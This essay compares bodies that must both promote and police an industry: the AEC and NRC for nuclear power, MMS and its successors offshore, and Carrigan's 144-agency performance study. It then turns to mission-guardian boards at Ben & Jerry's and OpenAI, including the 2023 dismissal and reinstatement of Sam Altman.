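Two American agencies had to set safety standards for an industry while also helping it to grow. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did this for nuclear power from 1954 to 1975, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS) for offshore oil and gas from 1982 to 2010. The government eventually split both agencies, but since 2025 President Trump's administration has been bringing the two jobs closer together again in both industries.

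### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and put it in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage them and to regulate their safety. According to *Our History*, a page by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

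The two jobs clashed within two years. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. It was a fast breeder, which produces more fuel than it uses, and engineers had little experience with the type. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said nobody yet knew enough to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway, on the condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. *Controlling the Atom*, a history by Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, covers the dispute in two of its 14 chapters.

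Formally this was a compromise, because the companies still needed a second permit to operate the reactor. But the more they spent on construction, the harder it would be for the AEC to refuse that permit. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the AEC's decision. Five years later some of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, although the accident did not harm the public.

Also in 1961, the AEC moved its regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, to a new director of regulation. The director reported to the five commissioners, who were still responsible for both promotion and regulation.

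A dispute over emergency cooling showed that the AEC's regulators, though they had their own director, still depended on its reactor developers for evidence. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a back-up system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model, and most of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC had little better evidence that they would work, partly because the division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research and gave priority to breeder reactors.

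The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and held hearings on them from January 1972 to July 1973, where some scientists from its own laboratories expressed doubts. It then tightened the rules, for example by lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal casing around the fuel in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. So the AEC could still strengthen safety rules, but it took a long public argument.

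By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. The oil crisis added another reason to act, because Congress also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research together. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate research agency took over most of the Atomic Energy Commission's other work. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, as Wellock and Boyle recount in *Atomic Fission* (2025).

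### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed

Congress gave the NRC its own research office, so the regulators no longer had to ask the promoters to pay for safety tests. The NRC could also claim to be impartial. In a post about the split, the NRC (2014) wrote that its independence from the Department of Energy was "no small matter".

A single mandate did not prevent accidents, however. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. Like NASA, the NRC recognised what it had neglected only after an accident. It then paid much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that could lead to a severe accident.

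Others think the NRC has been too cautious. Trump made this case in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of its caution.

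The numbers aren't enough to establish that, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the early 1970s, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled many reactors they already had permission to build. But the complaint has some basis in theory. An agency whose only goal is safety may ask for too much of it, because a power station that nobody builds, like a drug that nobody develops, rarely causes a scandal.

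### How the second mandate came back

Congress took a first step in 2024 with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Hanson (2025), then the NRC's chair, argued in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that this was not an instruction to promote the industry, and pointed out that an agency told to avoid unnecessary limits may still impose necessary ones. An early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 law, but Congress dropped that idea.

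Another commissioner, Marzano, agreed, but thought the NRC could still take some account of society's need for nuclear power. *Commissioner Marzano’s Comments on SECY-24-0083* (Marzano, 2025) quotes a letter to the NRC's first chair from Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee had produced the 1974 law. Ribicoff warned that the NRC "should not be insensitive" to the country's need for a strong nuclear industry, so the single mandate had never required complete indifference to the industry's fate.

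The NRC's old mission statement was about licensing and regulating nuclear materials to protect the public (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*). The new one, which the NRC announced in January 2025, adds "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology "for the benefit of society and the environment" (NRC, 2025). Hanson had opposed the phrase about benefit because the law allows the NRC to judge only whether a reactor is safe and secure enough, and its staff would have no way to act on anything broader. Trump dismissed Hanson from the commission in June 2025.

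Executive Order 14300 went further, requiring the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also sets a target to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. An executive order cannot repeal a law, so the NRC must still find that a reactor gives the public adequate protection before it issues a licence. But the order can affect how much evidence the NRC asks for and how long it spends reviewing that evidence.

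The proposed radiation rules show how this could matter. Nuclear plants currently have to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 10 units a year and a plant's workers receive 8. If the plant could cheaply reduce this to 5, ALARA would require it to, whereas a limit alone would let the dose stay at 8. ALARA is itself a compromise between safety and cost, because plants don't have to make reductions that are unreasonably expensive.

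In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace ALARA with defined thresholds. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for the scientific reasons for the proposal in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), and counted 27 sets of new rules under the order, affecting 47 regulations. The order's case against ALARA is that the NRC has no sound basis for assuming that even the smallest dose of radiation does harm. According to the NRC's own history, the danger of low doses is an open scientific question, so the proposal could be a correction, a concession to the industry or both.

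The NRC's completed rules are milder than the order's language. Trump told the agency not to re-examine risks that the Energy Department or the military had already dealt with when testing a reactor design. That would make the regulator rely partly on the promoter's judgement, since the Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional work. The rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies use those tests in their applications. But they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements, and the NRC will evaluate the safety of each commercial project, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

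In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chair supported the change. Fermi was novel, so the committee would presumably still review a reactor like it, but it might no longer catch a fault in a design that everyone considers routine.

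The NRC is therefore still separate from the Energy Department, but it no longer has only one mandate. Its current chair, Ho Nieh, defends its autonomy while calling for faster licensing to meet the growing need for power, according to *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026). Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not develop or fund reactors, so its staff have no projects of their own to protect. The pressure comes instead from the president, who appoints the commissioners.

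### Leasing, revenue and safety offshore

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, after Congress held hearings on inefficiency in the government's management of offshore energy. MMS leased areas of seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the safety of drilling. Safety checks could set back the other two goals. If a well will produce 10,000 barrels a day at $80 each, and the government takes 18.75 per cent, each day's delay postpones $150,000 of public revenue. The company also has to pay for the idle rig.

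In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased, killed 11 workers. Several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that his department would break up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2010 a new office was collecting the revenue. A year later the department divided the rest of MMS's work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

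On 10 July 2026 the current interior secretary, Doug Burgum, partly reversed that split by signing an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection remains separate, to avoid conflicts of interest. In the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argues that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that one bureau can consider safety at every stage from leasing to the removal of old platforms. The safety rules introduced after the spill remain in force.

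Burgum also cites reviews that attributed the disaster mainly to the companies' operations rather than to how MMS was organised. This is a weak argument for the merger, because a safety regulator exists to catch such failures. A 2011 federal investigation concluded that combining leasing and safety had caused "a confusion of goals" that made MMS less effective and more open to outside pressure, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thinks the new agency could still focus on safety if its designers get the structure right.

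Funding may matter as much as structure. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while also giving them the job of leasing the seabed for mining. Burgum says he wants more inspectors and that the savings will come from centralising office functions. If so, the number of inspectors should hold steady or rise as total staff falls.

### Whether politics made MMS lax

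*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral dissertation that includes a detailed study of MMS, argues that political and public demand for more domestic oil helps explain the agency's failure. Such preferences can determine an agency's priorities even when its own goals conflict. The dissertation argues that the more obvious explanation, that MMS's interest in revenue made it go easy on the companies that paid, gives too much weight to the agency's structure.

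Several facts fit this account. MMS based its revenue operation in Colorado and its largest drilling office in Louisiana, so the people who collected the money did not supervise the people who inspected the rigs. In 1995 Congress gave up revenue to encourage drilling by waiving royalties on some deepwater leases. President Obama proposed opening new areas to drilling in March 2010, three weeks before the explosion. According to AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)*, both parties also criticised MMS for failing to collect all the royalties that companies owed, a failure that would be surprising if its revenue goal had captured the agency.

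These facts suggest that MMS's job of collecting revenue did not capture its safety work, but they don't show the same for its job of promoting production. Carrigan argues that the pressure to produce came mainly from outside the agency. One test is whether a separate safety agency would have been stricter under the same president and Congress.

The Trump administration first tried to relax Obama's safety rules for Arctic drilling while separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. It tried again in August 2026, less than a month after the bureaus merged, as Anchondo reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (2026). Having a separate safety bureau evidently wasn't enough to stop the administration from proposing looser rules.

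Structure still matters. A president can rewrite a published rule under either structure, but much of safety regulation consists of small decisions that no president sees, such as whether to accept a company's explanation of a strange test result. An inspector whose manager also has leasing targets may be more likely to accept it. The 2011 investigators' view that MMS's combined goals made it more open to outside pressure is compatible with Carrigan's, since the structure could have made the agency less able to resist political pressure.

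The new bureau seems to put production ahead of revenue too. Its first sale of a seabed mining lease brought in 20 cents an acre, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026). Its acting director, Matt Giacona, left soon after the merger for Halliburton, the company that cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well, as Patteson reports in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (2026). One such move proves little about his decisions in office. But regulators who hope to work for the industry have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and they would still have it if leasing were separated from safety.

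### A test on 144 agencies

After the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, governments reorganised regulators that also had other duties. Carrigan examined whether these were unlucky cases or part of a pattern, using scores that the White House budget office under President George W. Bush gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. For each of 144 agencies, Carrigan averaged the part of the scores that measured whether programmes had met their goals, giving larger programmes more weight.

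| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Only regulation | 11 | 63.3 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the 106 agencies in the first two rows, which averaged 56.9. If the two groups really performed equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

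Carrigan then allowed for differences in politics and funding. The estimated equation was

score = 55.5 − 9.5 × mixed + 5.2 × conservatism + 0.2 × ln(funding)

Here "mixed" is 1 for an agency that combines regulation with other work and 0 for any other. Conservatism comes from a survey of experts, and ln(funding) is the natural logarithm of the agency's funding. A mixed agency would score 9.5 points lower than an unmixed one with the same conservatism and funding. The gap was also 9.5 points when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department. But the equation accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and one mixed agency scored 86.8, so an agency can combine the two kinds of work and still score well.

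The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2. Both did worse than programmes in agencies with one kind of work. This looks more like harm to both goals than like capture, in which one goal should do well at the other's expense. Biber's theory, for example, predicts that the goal that is harder to measure will suffer.

Mixed agencies may perform worse partly because their staff are less sure of the agency's goals. In a survey of federal employees, 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to those goals, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Carrigan found that this difference explained part of the gap in performance but not all of it. The problem was not simply having several kinds of work. When Carrigan tested combinations involving six other types of programme, such as grants, loans and research,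 only services that federal employees provide directly were clearly associated with worse performance.

Carrigan's averages count against a general tendency for regulation to lose, but they can't rule out capture in particular agencies. If regulation had taken over half of the mixed agencies and other work had taken over the rest, regulatory programmes might have scored 65 and other programmes 32 in the first half, with the scores reversed in the second. Both kinds of programme would then average 48.5, even though one kind of work had taken over in every agency.

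Another weakness of the scores is that budget officials judged each programme by its own targets, so a captured regulator could have scored well by setting itself easy ones. An agency that promised 1,000 inspections and carried them out would get a high score even if its inspectors overlooked every serious fault. The scores also favoured conservative agencies. When two agencies were about as far apart in political outlook as the Labor and Interior departments, the more conservative one tended to score 11 points higher, a bigger difference than the one associated with mixing roles. Carrigan's equation adjusts for political outlook, but only as accurately as the survey measured it.

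The data also cover a single administration and do not follow agencies as they combine or separate. Congress may have given mixed duties to agencies whose work was already difficult. Many of the 38 were not promoting the industry they regulated, so Carrigan tested the effect of mixing kinds of work rather than goals that directly conflict.

### When splitting an agency helps

Carrigan argues that the government should keep some mixed agencies whole despite the 9-point gap, because two goals can conflict even when the work behind them requires close cooperation. For example, the people who lease the seabed study its geology, and the people who check drilling plans need their findings.

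Suppose geologists find warning signs at 100 proposed wells. In a combined agency, the safety staff hear about 90 of them, but managers who want more oil let 30 of those go ahead without extra precautions, leaving 60 wells with precautions. In separate agencies, the safety staff act on every warning they receive, but they hear about only 55. The combined agency protects more wells, even though its managers overrule the safety staff on 30 of them. If the managers had let 40 wells go ahead without precautions, only 50 would have had them, and separate agencies would have protected more.

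An agency can also separate the two groups internally. This may reduce the conflict, but Carrigan warns that it can lose some of the cooperation that justified keeping them together. In 2010 Congress chose a partial separation for the Federal Reserve. It left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair to oversee that work, and gave consumer protection to a new bureau. The Federal Reserve's defenders had argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set interest rates, while critics had feared that it might set rates to protect banks it had supervised badly.

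The AEC's history suggests that regulators need their own commissioners and research money as well as their own chief. The 1974 law gave the NRC both, which protected it from the promoters, but the president and Congress could still change its priorities. A law that made a regulator's leaders hard to dismiss and guaranteed its budget would protect it more, but would also make it harder to correct if it were overcautious.

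The Marine Minerals Administration looks more like the AEC after 1961 than the NRC after 1975, because one director oversees both leasing and safety. Burgum's order gives that director nine months to set out clear lines of authority for enforcing safety. Those lines of authority will matter most if safety staff can stop a project that the leasing side wants, and if the director has to explain in writing any decision to overrule them.

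### What gave way at each agency

At the AEC, promoting nuclear power meant issuing permits quickly and keeping reactors affordable, while ensuring safety meant more tests and sometimes delay. The decisions fell to five commissioners, who answered to a president and Congress that wanted nuclear power to succeed. They put promotion ahead of safety over the Fermi permit and the research budget, but later gave some ground to safety on emergency cooling. The main loss was public trust, which the industry needed as much as its critics did. Safety regulation regained its force in 1975, when it got its own agency. The AEC is best described as a compromise that leaned towards promotion and eventually broke down, after which the two mandates were separated. It was not a clear case of capture, because safety concerns could still lead to changes in rules that mattered to the industry.

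The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was supposed to lease the seabed, collect the revenue and make companies take precautions that would slow both. Its managers decided how to balance these goals, under interior secretaries and a Congress that mostly wanted more oil. They neglected safety, which contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. The disaster killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill, although BP and its contractors were responsible for the well. This was probably a case of capture, in which MMS routinely put production ahead of safety, mostly under pressure from elected politicians. The evidence for this is weaker than the scale of the disaster suggests, because one failure does not show how MMS usually decided.

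Offshore safety recovered after 2010, with stricter rules and its own bureau. The rules remain, but the bureau no longer exists. The director of the Marine Minerals Administration must report to the interior secretary by July 2027 on what the agency has done to expand and modernise safety inspections.

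## Ben and Jerry's: a mission board with power over the owner

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the American ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with directors whom it could neither choose nor remove. This gave Ben & Jerry's social mission stronger protection than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence had, because President Trump could dismiss the commission's chair.

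Fried and Reiter (2026), legal scholars at Harvard, call such directors mission guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Investors do not choose these guardians, who may override investors for the sake of the mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have combined guardians with investors whose interests conflict sharply with the mission. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers, but does not say which dispute or which side.

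### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and wanted it to serve both profits and people, which they called the "double dip". By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 per cent from its peak, and potential buyers took an interest.

Under the agreement with Unilever, Ben & Jerry's had a board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of their own group. The agreement divided decisions as follows:

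| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance and daily operations | The chief executive |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" but had to work with the chief executive |
| Licences and other uses of the brand name | The chief executive, though the board could block a use that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity |
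| Charitable giving | The board |
| Anything else | Unilever and its chief executive |

The independent directors had a majority on the board but no staff of their own. All Ben & Jerry's employees, including those who ran its website, ultimately reported to a chief executive chosen by Unilever. Some decisions also fell under both sides' authority. For example, a licence to sell the ice cream abroad is both an ordinary business contract and a use of the brand name.

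The mission was loosely defined. The governing documents listed 11 priorities, such as sustainability, charity and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. They let the mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history. They described it as "progressive" and "nonpartisan", and referred to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities".

### Two decades of private disputes

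Until 2021 the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, although the independent directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. This account comes from the board's own later lawsuit. If it is accurate, the mission took priority in a decision that probably cost Unilever money.

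The company's political campaigns are weaker evidence of which goal would take priority in a conflict, because they could also attract customers. For example, it released ice cream flavours in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) describes an early campaign that helped the business. When the owner of Häagen-Dazs tried to obstruct the distribution of Ben & Jerry's, the founders ran a campaign that presented them as underdogs, which won public sympathy and helped them enter the national market.

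### The decision on sales in Israeli-controlled territory

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the West Bank and other territory that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by the activist Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. An amended licence dropped the territories that October, but Zinger kept selling in them. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales because of a customer's location, so the only way to stop selling in the settlements was to leave Israel.

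On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company also said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

The decision caused trouble for Unilever almost at once. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued in the United States, as did some Unilever shareholders. Ben & Jerry's also faced two class actions in Israel, where the competition authority opened an investigation.

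In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by handing over the business in Israel and the territories, along with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Zinger had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew the licence, but could now sell the ice cream indefinitely.

The board sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to make two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups. Mittal would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably refuse consent. In 2023 Unilever also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or otherwise benefit the farmers who grew them.

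This settlement led to a new dispute when Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose. In March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November the board sued again, accusing Unilever of missing payments and blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media. It later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of Trump and ousted a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

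### How the independent directors lost their seats

In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. It said the trustees had resisted "basic oversight" during an audit. That December Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, and kept just under 20 per cent of it.

A week after the split, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on directors' service (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The limit counted years already served, so it ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight sitting directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

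The former directors asked a federal court to reverse these changes. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, mainly because the agreement's exhaustive list of the independent directors' powers did not include suing on the company's behalf. Castel acknowledged that this limit was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board, according to Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*. The directors may still challenge the new rules on who can serve, and the claims over missed payments can proceed.

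The 2000 agreement gave the board authority to protect the mission, but the ruling exposes a serious weakness. If board members can't sue on the company's behalf, that authority depends heavily on the owner being willing to respect it.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights and social justice work, and a plan to replace the foundation. Cohen objected that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

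The foundation had already said in July that it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding (Fortune, 2026). Magnum disputes this and said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

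### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because a company needs money from investors and work from employees who own its shares, and its guardians may gradually give in to both groups. Guardians can also do too much because they are what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". Investors can reward a manager for higher profits and dismiss one who fails, but a mission to benefit society is too open-ended to reward guardians in a similar way, and nobody can dismiss those who pursue it badly.

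Guardians in this position may both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, because Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and Zinger gained a permanent right to sell the ice cream. Their other example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. They think a repeat is less likely at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of investors can remove the guardians.

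The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than the fall in Unilever's market value suggests. The company lost almost $10 billion in value in July 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of the news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. New York's $111 million holding was less than 0.1 per cent of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement 14 months later, but by then the company had also failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK, and an activist investor had joined the board.

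Unilever still faced years of lawsuits and political criticism. The independent directors could cause these problems for a parent far larger than Ben & Jerry's without bearing any of the consequences, so Fried and Reiter's point about incentives holds even if the loss was much smaller than they imply.

Their claim that the directors defeated their own mission is more convincing, since Zinger no longer needs anyone's consent to sell in the settlements. But the directors also won promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported, though they say Unilever has not paid all it owes. And Zinger gained the right to sell there because Unilever overrode the board. If the directors had been able to stop the transfer, the licence would have expired as they wanted. The case could therefore support giving guardians more power as well as less, because the board started a dispute it lacked the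 power to win.

Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misjudged their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. They also argue that the decision was partisan and fell outside the company's historical mission. That is debatable, because the mission statement covered injustice in international communities, and a flavour that celebrated Obama's presidency was partisan too.

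### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have less conflict

Other companies have long had controllers who choose their own successors. At Hershey, the American chocolate maker, they are the trustees of a charitable trust that holds about 80 per cent of the votes and uses its income from the company to support a school. If closing a factory would raise Hershey's profits, the trustees have a reason to favour it, because the school would get more money. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such reason to want the Waterbury factory closed.

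The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has a similar arrangement. The foundation that controls it is supposed to give the business a stable basis and to fund medical research, diabetes care and humanitarian work. It needs Novo Nordisk's profits for most of this. Fried and Reiter therefore expect only minor conflicts at both companies between the controllers and the other investors.

These missions mostly concern how to spend profits, whereas the board of Ben & Jerry's wanted to limit how the company earned them. The Hershey trustees' duty to the school gives them no reason to make the chocolate business less harmful if that would reduce its income. The two companies show that guardians and investors can coexist for a long time, but they provide little evidence about whether guardians can protect a mission that costs money.

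### The case for the board

Van den Hoek gives a more favourable account of the Ben & Jerry's board. She compares several ways to protect a company's mission and finds that formal control, such as the independent directors' majority, was "surprisingly resilient" and worked far better than contractual promises. A Fortune article (2026) that strongly supports the company's activism credits the company with more than $70 million in grants through the foundation and with helping to restore voting rights to over 1.5 million people in Florida.

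The grants are better evidence than the Florida campaign, because many other groups contributed to the campaign. Unilever had promised to continue charitable contributions for at least ten years, and they lasted well beyond that. The grants and the Waterbury factory suggest that the mission could prevail even when it cost the owner money. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the board, because customers associated the brand with good causes and Unilever might have kept supporting many of them anyway.

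Even van den Hoek thinks the sale to Unilever in 2000 "sealed its fate". The term limit supports this view. If the courts uphold it, the owner could have removed long-serving directors all along, so they were never as unaccountable as Fried and Reiter suggest. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this possibility but reply that for more than four years everyone acted as if the directors were unaccountable.

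### Compromise, then breakdown

To protect its profits, Unilever had to avoid disputes that would alienate customers and investors. The independent directors believed the mission sometimes required Ben and Jerry's to take positions that would start such disputes. The directors and the chief executive shared the decisions, but Unilever controlled the staff and the money.

For two decades the two sides compromised. Unilever accepted some costs for the mission, and the directors kept their complaints private. This broke down in 2021, when the directors took a position that Unilever would not accept. Unilever suffered years of disruption, but the mission's supporters lost more, including control of the brand in Israel, the foundation's funding and all the directors who had fought for the mission.

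The mission has not clearly recovered. The new directors have relevant experience, but they were appointed through a process that Cohen and the former directors dispute. Cohen's test is whether Ben & Jerry's "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". If the new board takes such a stand and Magnum lets the company publish it despite the cost, the mission will have regained some influence. If the company only supports causes that help sell ice cream, the profit goal will have captured the mission.

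## OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's directors had full legal control of their company, unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had no staff of their own and no say over finance. Yet when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, employees and Microsoft forced them to reverse the decision within five days.

### A charity with investors

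Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its goal was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, and its directors elected their own successors. If the directors neglected the mission, usually only a fellow director or a state attorney general could sue them.

The directors soon decided that donations would not cover the cost of their plans. In 2019, they moved the business and all its employees into a for-profit subsidiary to raise $1 billion from Microsoft. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. Investors would get nothing from licences to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which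 OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary, but had no vote on who ran it. The charity's directors controlled the subsidiary and apparently had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI told investors they would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to Fried and Reiter.

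This arrangement had a reasonable justification. A charity that could not afford enough computers would have little influence over how AI developed, so OpenAI could treat income as a means to its mission, as the nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia did. But the arrangement also gave a share of future profits to the people whose work and computers OpenAI needed.

### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI. At noon the board dismissed Altman in a video call that did not include Brockman. The board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned in protest.

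Safety was apparently part of the reason. Some directors reportedly thought Altman was releasing products too hastily and telling them too little about it. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that personal dislike may also have played a part.

Microsoft heard about the dismissal minutes before the public and began pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the board appointed an outsider as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman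 came back. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed it.

On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

| | Formal power over OpenAI | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Could dismiss the chief executive, refuse to resign or even close the company | Needed employees to do the work and Microsoft to supply the computers |
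| Employees | None | Could leave together for jobs at Microsoft |
| Microsoft | No vote on the board | Could hire the employees and withhold money and computing power |

Nobody could have voted the directors out, so they could legally have kept their seats. But they might have been left with about 70 employees, while the other 700 continued similar work at Microsoft, where no charity could overrule the investors. Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if its researchers had dispersed or stopped doing this work.

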